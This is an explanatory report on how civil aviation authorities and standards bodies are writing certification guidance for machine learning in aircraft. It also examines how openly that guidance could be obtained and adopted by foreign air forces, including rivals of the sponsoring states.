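# Civil Certification Guidance for Machine Learning in Aircraft and Its Use by Rival Air Forces

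## How aircraft software is approved and why learned software does not fit

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft to fly safely. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets its safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. Since the early 1980s, aviation authorities and manufacturers have developed a method for approving software that people write from written requirements. In machine learning, nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. Instead, a developer collects examples, and a training process adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match them.

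Civil aviation bodies are now writing public rules for approving such models. Air forces want the same kind of software, and any air force can study the rules, including one that might one day fight the states that sponsored the rules. Whether that air force could use them as its assurance doctrine (its settled way of deciding that a system is safe enough to use) depends first on how civil approval works and how much of it is written into the standards.

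### Requirements, applicants and accepted means

For large aeroplanes, the central legal provisions are 25.1301 and 25.1309 in both the European and the American rulebooks. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) paraphrases them as requiring a system to do its intended job safely in every foreseeable operating and environmental condition.

The company seeking approval, the applicant, must propose a way of showing compliance and persuade the authority to accept it. Most applicants use industry standards, which are written by committees of engineers. An authority publishes a notice recognising a particular standard as a means of compliance, a method it accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises DO-178C, published by the American standards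 body RTCA, and its equivalent ED-12C, published by RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE. The notice describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant may devise another, but must then show an equivalent level of software safety and win EASA's approval for the specific product. The American counterpart, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is also voluntary, but an applicant who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

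Few applicants have much reason to depart from the guidance. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, point out that a company using a novel method risks rejection by the authority after the work is done. Developers therefore follow the guidance in most of their work, even though it is voluntary.

According to the 2021 survey, machine learning should require no change to the regulation if training finishes before the aircraft flies. A neural network can be held to the same requirement as any other component, which is to do its job safely in foreseeable conditions. The problem is with the standards, which set out the accepted ways of showing that a component meets this requirement.

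### From a hazard to an assurance level

Four documents provide most of the guidance for approving a conventional system. ARP4761A, from the engineering body SAE International, gives methods for assessing safety. ARP4754B, also from SAE, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Below them, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware.

Engineers start with the aircraft's functions rather than its equipment. They list what the aircraft must do (steer, brake, show altitude, warn of fire), ask what would happen if each function stopped or malfunctioned, and grade each failure by its effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on provision 25.1309, defines five grades and sets a tolerable frequency for four of them. Each grade also has a development assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence a developer must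 produce.

| Failure severity | Effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
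| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The probabilities are averages over the whole life of a fleet. If a type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hazardous failure would occur about six times over that period. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures is 0.06, so there would probably be none. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

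Numbers of this kind work well for parts that wear out or break at random but poorly for software, which fails because someone made a mistake in a requirement, a design or a line of code. The mistake is there from the first flight. Engineers could once find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. For complex, interconnected systems, the FAA considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

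Development assurance is all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. It provides indirect evidence of safety. A DAL A certificate for software means that the developer satisfied every objective that DO-178C sets for level A, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The authority accepts meeting those objectives as good enough for a function whose failure could kill everyone on board.

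After engineers determine a hazard's severity, they follow the guidance in ARP4754B to write system requirements and choose an architecture, with backups and monitors where the hazard requires them. They then assign the requirements to individual software and hardware items, each with its DAL.

### One requirement, followed down to a line of code

To illustrate the evidence, suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots when they are about to land with the wheels up. If the safety assessment classifies a silent loss of this warning as major, the software is DAL C. The system requirement might be to sound a horn within one second when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down.

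The software team turns this into a high-level requirement that the software switch on the horn after three consecutive readings show a height under 500 feet and an unlocked gear. A low-level requirement then gives the programmer the exact steps. Ten times a second, the software compares the height with 500 feet. If the height is lower and the gear is unlocked, it adds one to a counter; otherwise it sets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches three, it switches on the horn. The programmer writes the check for height and gear as `if (height_ft < 500 && !gear_locked)`.

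Testers write the tests from the requirements, not the code. A tester feeds in 499 feet with the gear unlocked for three readings and expects the horn to sound. At 500 feet, it should stay silent. Other tests use abnormal inputs, such as a failed height sensor, to check that the software handles them.

Every item in this sequence is linked to the items directly above and below it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the principle of DO-178 as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Reviewers can follow the links down to check that programmers have implemented every requirement, and up to check that every line of code is there for a reason. If a line traces to no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the line should not be in the aircraft.

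As a last check, the developer measures coverage, meaning which parts of the code the requirement-based tests ran. At DAL C the tests must execute every statement. At DAL A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the line above, that takes three tests: low and unlocked (horn), high and unlocked (no horn), and low and locked (no horn). Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. This inference works because in ordinary software different behaviour comes from different paths through the code.

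### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Luettig and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart tried current certification methods on a real but modest learned system. Their ADIMA software identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring how voltage varies with current, so that the computer can assign each device a suitable task. The demonstration used coloured LED lamps. The function rates DAL D in cabin lighting and DAL A in emergency lighting. In their hazard assessment, the team graded it as catastrophic if the system mistakes another device for a lamp and drives it accordingly, because this could start a fire.

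The team could write an ordinary high-level requirement: identify each known lamp colour, and return an error when an unknown device is connected. The next step down has no counterpart in conventional practice, because no engineer wrote a low-level requirement saying which curve means green. The team measured 20 lamps of each of four colours, 20 times each, and a training process derived the colour boundaries from those 1,600 curves. Luettig and colleagues treat the data as the low-level requirements. A reviewer can judge a written requirement by reading it, but has to judge the curves by asking what is missing from them.

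Tracing fails next, even though the code that runs a neural network is short and conventional. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer, and a developer can trace each of those lines to a requirement to multiply and add. But the network's behaviour depends on the stored numbers, called weights, which the Stuttgart team exported from the training software into a data file. No single weight stands for "green" or for "return an error". *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* concludes that tracing can no longer demonstrate that an implementation is complete. The upward check fails too, because no reviewer can identify a weight that shouldn't be there.

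Coverage loses its meaning for a related reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Full coverage then shows only that the multiplication routine runs, whereas in the horn example it gave the developer some information about behaviour. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour in the same way.

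The Stuttgart results show a kind of error that the old checks can miss. The classifying network scored perfectly on its training and validation data, but when given motors or empty sockets, it labelled every one as a lamp, mostly with a confidence score of 100%. This was the failure in the hazard assessment that could start a fire, and it occurred without a bug in the code. The team had foreseen the problem and placed a second network in front of the first to reject unfamiliar curves. It rejected the motors and empty sockets, but later tests included a different make of green lamp whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The second network accepted it, and the classifier got the colour wrong because it had learned green only from the lamps the team had measured. ADIMA is a laboratory system with four classes and a very small network, so little can be inferred from its error rates about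 a runway detector, but the same mechanism would apply there and be harder to spot.

Learned software is difficult to certify because engineers cannot predict its output for an input unlike those in the training set, or how much a small change in the input will change the output. People often attribute the difficulty to randomness, but Monzon Diaz notes in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* that a trained model always returns the same output for the same input, and is in that sense as deterministic as any other program.

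Learned software therefore does not fit neatly into either of the problems that safety assessment recognises, developer error and random hardware failure. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a model required to recognise an object with 98% probability. If tests confirm this figure, the developer has made no error and no part has failed, but the model is still wrong one time in fifty. Its performance may also decline in service as conditions diverge from the training data. This resembles random hardware failure, except that ageing is not the only cause. One option is to keep treating the model as software and rely on a disciplined development process. The other is to calculate a reliability figure for the model and include it in the safety assessment alongside those for pumps and sensors, but there is not yet an agreed way to calculate it.

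Aviation has accepted statistical performance before. Luettig and colleagues point to satellite navigation, whose accuracy requirement is set at 95% probability, and to automatic landing, where applicants use trial approaches to show that the aircraft will very rarely touch down too near the start of the runway. These precedents are only partly encouraging for software that interprets camera images. A test programme can span the fairly short list of physical quantities that affect an automatic landing, such as wind, weight and centre of gravity, but there is no such list for what can vary in a camera image.

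### The 2021 Statement of Concerns

In 2021, a joint aerospace industry committee, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, formally set out these problems. It reviewed the existing standards for systems, software and hardware against the way developers typically build machine learning. SAE International published the result in April as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE published the European edition, ER-022, in May as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes the document as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for machine learning. The committee meant it as the groundwork for its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

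Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarise the concerns. The broadest is that the existing standards were not designed for specifications made of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with statistical design. This causes problems with capturing requirements, tracing them and representing a design explicitly. The committee also worried about whether training data are complete, correct and representative, because gaps in them can lead to unintended behaviour that ordinary verification is poorly suited to detect. Engineers and pilots may be unable to explain an output. A conventional system that receives a statistical estimate also has to allow for the estimate's uncertainty, which matters for monitoring and for recording what happened.

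Reports differ on how severe this verdict was. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that existing standards were inadequate for safety-critical AI, so the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported more narrowly that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The narrower reading fits the standard the committee went on to plan, which inserts a layer for machine learning between the system level and the item level and leaves DO-178C and DO-254 as they are. EASA and the FAA have both endorsed the concerns but disagree on how to respond. EASA has added what it calls learning assurance, a set of activities meant to give confidence in the trained model and its data where tracing from requirements cannot.

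The gap also varies by level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examined the objectives of the conventional standards for a DAL D system. It found that a developer could meet all the applicable ones with standard activities, provided that the model learned from labelled examples and stayed fixed afterwards, and that the developer divided the work between system and item level in a particular way. This probably does not contradict the Statement of Concerns, because at DAL D, as Luettig and colleagues note, a developer may need to give assurance only for the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements start to apply at DAL C, and a developer using a neural network has nothing to present for them.

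For example, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this function for its low criticality, since it is DAL D and the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance within the existing framework, based on evidence about the network's design, training data and measured performance.

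### Military aircraft stand outside this system

None of these rules binds an air force. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft and not to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. The 2018 European Union regulation that defines EASA's powers likewise exempts aircraft while they carry out military activities under a member state's control. Each state therefore judges the airworthiness of its own military aircraft. The Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr does this in Germany and the Military Aviation Authority does it in the United Kingdom, while the US Air Force, Navy and Army each run their own process.

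A civil authority judges a design that a company wants to sell to airlines. For military aircraft, the same government is regulator, buyer and operator, and a senior official can accept a known risk for the sake of the mission. The military can also grade harm differently. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same top severity class as a death.

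Even so, military authorities borrow heavily from civil practice. Their suppliers often build for both markets and already hold the evidence DO-178C requires. European military authorities, working through the European Defence Agency, wrote shared airworthiness requirements modeled on EASA's. The Airbus A400M military transport has a civil type certificate from EASA, while military authorities dealt with the functions that no airliner has. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a thesis on military aviation, uses the A400M's software to illustrate how the two kinds of certification combine. It also finds that military work on machine learning has lagged behind civil work.

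A standard such as DO-178C becomes a means of compliance when an authority decides to accept it. A military authority in any country can do this with any text it can obtain, without anyone's permission. It would then have to supply people to judge whether an applicant's evidence is good enough.

It would also have to rework the hazard assessment at the start of the chain. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) grew out of the American and European rules for large civil aeroplanes, which address the hazards of airline flying. The external events that the FAA requires an applicant to consider include gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes, but exclude sabotage and similar intentional acts. Separate civil standards cover tampering with an aircraft's electronics, but not someone shooting at the aircraft. If a learned function that warns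 a pilot of an approaching missile failed silently, the failure might rate as minor or as having no safety effect on a literal reading of the civil definitions, because the harm comes only through a hostile act that the assessment leaves out. The function would then get DAL D or E, and the developer would have to provide very little evidence for it.

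## Which documents exist and who can read them

An air force can adopt a civil document only if it can get a copy and the document is complete enough to follow. By late 2026, civil aviation bodies had written hundreds of pages on machine learning in aircraft but had not completed a rule or a development standard. EASA publishes its documents for free. The joint committee of SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 sells its finished reports and restricts its drafts to members, except that anyone who registered could read the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 for six weeks in 2025.

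### EASA's roadmaps and concept papers

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) updated it. Both are plans for the agency's own work of exploring the subject, writing trial guidance and then turning that guidance into rules, so a developer could not use either one to show that a model is safe. The first roadmap concentrated on machine learning. The second covers more techniques because EASA had found that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards older methods, in which engineers write the system's knowledge as explicit rules.

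EASA sorts applications into four levels by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, restates the scheme. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA has written its guidance in roughly that order, starting with Level 1.

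Much of the method came from work with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera system to guide aircraft to a landing. EASA and Daedalean published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in 2020 and a sequel in 2021. The first report introduced the W-shaped process, which joins a V-shaped process for building and checking the model to another for implementing it on the aircraft. The sequel gave more detail on implementation and on how far engineers can explain a model's outputs. Both are research reports with no legal standing, but EASA reused the landing system as a worked example in its later guidance.

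EASA has issued that guidance as "concept papers". The first, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, came out in December 2021 and has 174 pages. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and has 283. It first covers an analysis in which the developer describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Later chapters cover AI assurance, human factors, ways to reduce any remaining risk, and how to adjust the objectives to the risk of the application.

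About 80 pages of Issue 2 are worked examples, including Daedalean's landing system, a Boeing project on automatic taxiing and software that looks for damage in X-ray images. EASA had only partially applied the guidelines to these cases. Another 27 pages list questions on ethics, adapted from a European Union checklist. The learning assurance process, probably the part an air force would want most, takes up fewer than 40 pages.

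EASA called the objectives in these papers usable, but not "definitive or detailed guidance". It accepted no liability for the papers' accuracy and warned that the information in them does not guarantee approval. EASA gives them force one project at a time. When an applicant proposes a learned component, the agency can refer to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how it and the applicant will handle a new or difficult point. It can also impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a product that the existing rules did not foresee. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, report that EASA has already worked this way with several manufacturers and suppliers.

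EASA (2026) released a third issue in June and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, symbolic AI (explicit-rule methods) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties instead of labelled examples. It also considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Of the three issues, this is the one an air force would need most if it were planning an uncrewed aircraft that must keep operating after losing contact with its operator, but it is also the least settled. On 5 December 2026 EASA's page *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described it as "proposed".

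### The draft European rules

EASA always intended the concept papers as a basis for rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave it a reason to start writing them. Article 108 amends the basic regulation on civil aviation so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742, divides the response into four steps. EASA is to propose a general framework, write general means of compliance and guidance for it, adapt the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and then do the same for other domains such as airports. It plans to amend 17 sets of European rules, from airworthiness to drone operations and ground handling, starting from Issue 2 of the concept paper.

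EASA published the general part on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists its subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and reports that EASA wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). An NPA is a consultation draft with no legal force, and EASA may change it before adopting anything.

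The comment period closed in March 2026. Six months later EASA had still not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also promised a second NPA during 2026, to apply the general framework to individual domains, including airworthiness. The second NPA had not appeared by September, and the list of recent documents that EASA gave the Asian and Pacific authorities the same week includes only the first. Europe therefore has draft general principles and specifications, but has not yet proposed the amendments that would apply them to aircraft approval.

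### The joint committee's standard

EUROCAE and SAE International set up their joint committee in June 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. The committee was supposed to produce its first report, the Statement of Concerns, within six months, according to its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*. The report took until April 2021. SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) followed in December 2024, with a EUROCAE edition numbered ER-027. It is a 25-page classification of AI techniques, and the committee expressly excluded guidance, objectives and safety considerations from it.

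The objectives for developers are in ARP6983/ED-324, which has taken longer still. The committee updated the FAA on its progress in August 2025 in a slide presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). SAE members had voted on a draft that spring and sent in about 1,800 comments. The committee then finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

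The standard had not been published by the end of June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In late October the committee's page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That date may be a placeholder, because the same page gives 31 December as the publication date of both earlier reports, though SAE issued them on other days. The committee's members sounded confident in April, when EUROCAE (2026) held a panel called "The first AI Standard is on its Way". The speakers included Guillaume Soudain of EASA, who wrote the first two concept papers.

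The draft's title has also changed, from "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", which EUROCAE was using in August 2025, to "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". The new title is narrower because it replaces AI with machine learning and drops certification approval, but the content had already narrowed. Draft 7 applied only to models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and only up to DAL C. It covered crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control equipment, but left out information security and human factors. The word "considerations" also appears in the full title of DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, so it need not mean a weaker document.

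The committee now plans separate reports on most of what it left out. It hopes to publish those on human factors and security by the end of 2026, and one on reinforcement learning by mid-2027. It has postponed a report of worked use cases from the second quarter of 2026 to mid-2027. The committee told the FAA that a second issue of the standard would cover reinforcement learning. That issue is probably some years away, since the 2027 report on reinforcement learning will only analyze what the first issue lacks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, there is no agreement even on initial guidance for DAL A and B.

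These delays have affected EASA's rulemaking. While the draft was still under review, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA's main worry was whether the standard would be ready in time for RMT.0742. It was not ready, and EASA referred to the draft in its NPA. For EASA to recognise the final text as a means of compliance, the text must apply to both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover a learned component from requirements through to installation, and reflect practice across a wide range of companies.

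### The FAA's approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and standards-first, and the American one bottom-up and applications-first. EASA wrote general guidance before approving any product. The FAA began later, meeting with industry in 2022 and 2023, and published its own roadmap in 2024. Its policy is to use existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient, to start with low-criticality functions, and to consider at first only models that no longer learn once installed. When a project raises a new question, the FAA settles it with that applicant in an issue paper, the American counterpart of EASA's Certification Review Item. It did this for the Collins software that recommends cruising altitudes.

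The FAA takes part in the joint committee but thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on testing the finished model. It wants applicants to state and prove measurable properties of that model, such as how closely its outputs match the correct answers, how large an error to expect in use, and how much a slight change in the input changes the output. It also wants evidence of how the model behaves outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. EASA asks for much of this evidence too, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give it, but manufacturers could still have to prove the same component twice.

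The authorities are trying to prevent that. In June 2026 they agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). It is too early to tell whether the reviews will produce a common position on ARP6983/ED-324.

The European approach is far more useful to an outsider looking for a doctrine to adopt because it produces general texts, while the American approach leaves much of its detail in project files. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge both authorities to publish more detailed issue papers and review items for common uses of AI, which suggests that companies outside a project currently learn little from these documents. American research is easier to find. For example, the US Department of Transportation's online library lists *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning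 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on three years of work and evaluates current methods of verifying and validating learned systems.

### What an outsider can obtain

| Text | Date | Standing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA roadmaps | 2020, 2023 | Plans | Free download |
| EASA and Daedalean reports | 2020, 2021 | Research | Free download |
| Concept paper, Issues 1 and 2 | 2021, 2024 | Non-binding guidance | Free download |
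| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Free download |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft rules | Free download |
| Statement of Concerns (AIR6988/ER-022) | 2021 | Information report | For sale; free to full EUROCAE members |
| Taxonomy (AIR6987/ER-027) | 2024 | Information report | For sale; free to full EUROCAE members |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Target end of 2026 | Draft standard | Open to registered non-members in August and September 2025; otherwise members |
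| Committee minutes and working drafts | Since 2019 | Internal papers | Members |
| Issue papers and Certification Review Items | Project by project | Agreed between authority and applicant | Generally the parties only |

EASA's guidance is the most useful part of this list, and EASA promotes it abroad. In its September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA offered its work as a source of common terminology and of questions to ask applicants. EASA also said that authorities do not need to copy the European model unchanged.

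The draft standard was almost as easy to get while the consultation lasted. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to register on its website for access to consultations only. Anyone who registered could read Draft 7 and comment on it until mid-September. Much can still be learned about the draft from free sources. The committee's slides for the FAA define the machine learning constituent, the unit to which the standard applies, and explain how the draft relates to existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft's main processes one by one. Its central ideas, including learning assurance and the W-shaped process, also appear in EASA's concept papers.

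Such a reader does not have the exact wording of the objectives or the list of those that apply at each assurance level. An auditor needs both to decide whether a developer has done enough. Draft 7 is also no longer current, since the committee has been revising it in response to comments. An air force that built its procedures on the 2025 text would have to check them against the published standard.

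Copyright is a minor obstacle because it protects the wording of a text, not the method it describes, so an air force could write its own manual using the same method. EASA allows anyone to reproduce the 2023 roadmap if they acknowledge the source, but it reserves its rights in the concept papers. SAE forbids redistributing even its slides without permission.

### Who may join the committee

EUROCAE members can read working drafts and minutes, which show how the committee reached its decisions and which alternatives it rejected. Limited membership costs €700 a year for an individual or €950 for an organisation, and gives access to one working group and free copies of what that group produces. Full members can join any number of groups, read all the groups' papers and nominate people to chair them. They pay between €1,000 and €28,000 a year, depending mainly on turnover. EUROCAE also offers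 a three-month trial with access to one group's workspace.

EUROCAE's annual report sets out these fees and rights and mentions no nationality requirement. At the end of 2025 EUROCAE had 478 members in 45 countries, 23% of them from outside the area of the European Civil Aviation Conference, an association of European states. Its members include military bodies, such as the German Military Aviation Authority, and Chinese aerospace organisations. The US-based SAE International admits engineers to its committees as individual experts, not as delegates of their employers.

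Membership brings influence as well as access, because members of the working group can argue for changes while the text is still open and EUROCAE publishes standards by consensus. The cost of membership is trivial for a government or a large manufacturer, whose main expense is the time of engineers who know enough to follow the discussion.

### Export control

Export controls do little to restrict access to these documents. The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover civil and dual-use technology, do not apply to published technology, and a text counts as published if the public can download or buy it without restriction, so both free and paid standards are exempt. A members-only draft may not be, but since 2022 the Commerce Department has allowed companies to share less sensitive technology to develop a standard, even with firms on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Work on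 more sensitive technology needs more care. EUROCAE reports that another of its groups, which is writing a standard for antennas that make satellite navigation more resilient, is preparing an internal report on how to comply with export rules. American arms regulations also exempt information in the public domain, but they control assistance too. An American engineer who helped a foreign air force apply a public standard to a combat aircraft would generally need government authorisation, which the United States would almost certainly refuse for China.

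## Deciding how much assurance a learned component needs

EASA's second concept paper lists more than 120 objectives, on subjects ranging from training data to the gestures a pilot might use to command a system. A developer has to work out which ones apply, based on how much authority the system has over decisions and how much harm it could do by failing. An air force can apply both tests to its own aircraft with little rewording, but they give odd results for some sensors and weapons because they measure danger to the flight and not the consequences of the mission.

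### Who takes the decision

EASA based its levels on a model of automation, published by Parasuraman and colleagues in 2000, that divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The level depends on which of these steps the system performs and how far its human user can overrule it. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

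| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting incoming information for the crew |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps a person choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Setting up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to land |
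| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions fairly independently; the user can still stop every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares out tasks with a human pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when an alert calls for this | Limited | A drone in a fleet whose supervisor can end its flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | The ADIMA lamp identifier, as its developers classed it |

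Current cockpit projects tend to be near the top of this table. Ryan describes one that EASA chose as a finalist in a September 2026 competition. The system helps crews compare options and notice uncertainty, but the pilot still makes the decision, so it is probably Level 1B.

The applicant classifies the system by the whole task that a person shares with it, not by its smaller internal functions, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. A system that can work at several levels takes the highest one. Suppose a remote operator normally directs a drone, but the drone can finish its mission alone if an enemy jams the radio link. It would count as Level 3B even if it almost always flew under direct control. The 2024 concept paper has no objectives for Level 3. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, where the user can always step in, but expects to have to reconsider it for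 Level 3.

The proposed third issue begins to fill this gap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising its opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system replaces the human monitor. Delegated oversight would be the relevant kind for the jammed drone, since no human could contact it.

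### How much harm a failure could do

The DAL comes from the safety assessment and is largely independent of the AI level. For example, a model that only estimates the aircraft's height for the pilot is Level 1A, but a wrong estimate in cloud could kill everyone on board.

EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at DAL C or D. It restricts unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, to DAL D. EASA says it set these limits because there is little operating experience with its guidance and nobody has yet worked out acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

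In a conventional system, if two independent items must both fail before harm occurs, a designer can normally develop at least one of them to a lower DAL than the function would otherwise need. EASA does not yet allow this reduction for items inside a machine learning constituent, so a developer cannot justify less evidence for two neural networks by having them check each other.

The DAL determines whether the developer must meet an objective with independence, must meet it without independence, or may skip it. Independence means that someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Luettig and colleagues identify several objectives that a developer can skip at DAL D. The developer need not qualify the hardware and software used for training, or analyse whether the training algorithm is stable. The developer also need not calculate and then test a numerical limit on how much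 worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. Two other optional steps are a separate check that the data and the operational design domain are appropriate, and the formal confirmation that verification is complete.

Omitting the limit on performance with new data is significant because, of all the objectives in the list, it comes closest to guaranteeing performance on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the other objectives apply at every DAL, so a DAL D project still involves a lot of work.

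The AI level mainly affects the objectives for how people and systems work together. For example, EASA wants a system to be able to share its picture of the situation with the user and accept a change in who does which task. These abilities distinguish Level 2B from lower levels, so such objectives have little meaning for a Level 1A system that only sorts information. Projects at every level have to start with a full analysis of safety, security and ethics.

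EASA may soon let some applicants argue for a lower DAL. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed third issue would allow a reduction of one level if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the DAL below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. Air forces might like this, since a learned system for evading missiles could save more aircraft than it lost. But the saving would depend on how often and how well an enemy fired, which is much harder to estimate than the accident rate of an airline fleet.

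### A trial of the method on ADIMA

Luettig and colleagues applied the second concept paper to ADIMA, their system for identifying lamps. Their hazard assessment rated one kind of error catastrophic because of the fire risk, and rated several other failures less severe. Detecting nothing has no effect for cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but is hazardous for the emergency lights themselves. Reporting a broken lamp as healthy is rated major, and a wrong colour has no safety effect.

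The emergency version is assigned DAL A and the cabin version only DAL D. A fire could presumably start as easily in a cabin circuit as in an emergency one, so the cabin version's lower level makes sense only if something outside the learned component prevents such a fire.

The team classed ADIMA, a lamp identifier, as Level 3B because no crew member sees it working. It therefore has the same level as an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own route. The level describes only authority and does not measure danger.

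The researchers matched their tests and documents to most of the objectives on requirements, data, training and implementation. They left about 20 objectives uncovered. Seven of these do not apply at DAL D, including those on performance with new data. Others call for plans or for formal validation and verification procedures, which the researchers considered outside their project's scope.

Independence was also a problem for a small university team. Three people divided the data collection, but the person who gathered the test data also analysed the results and wrote the implementation. The team acknowledged that it could not provide the independence that some objectives require at DAL A and B.

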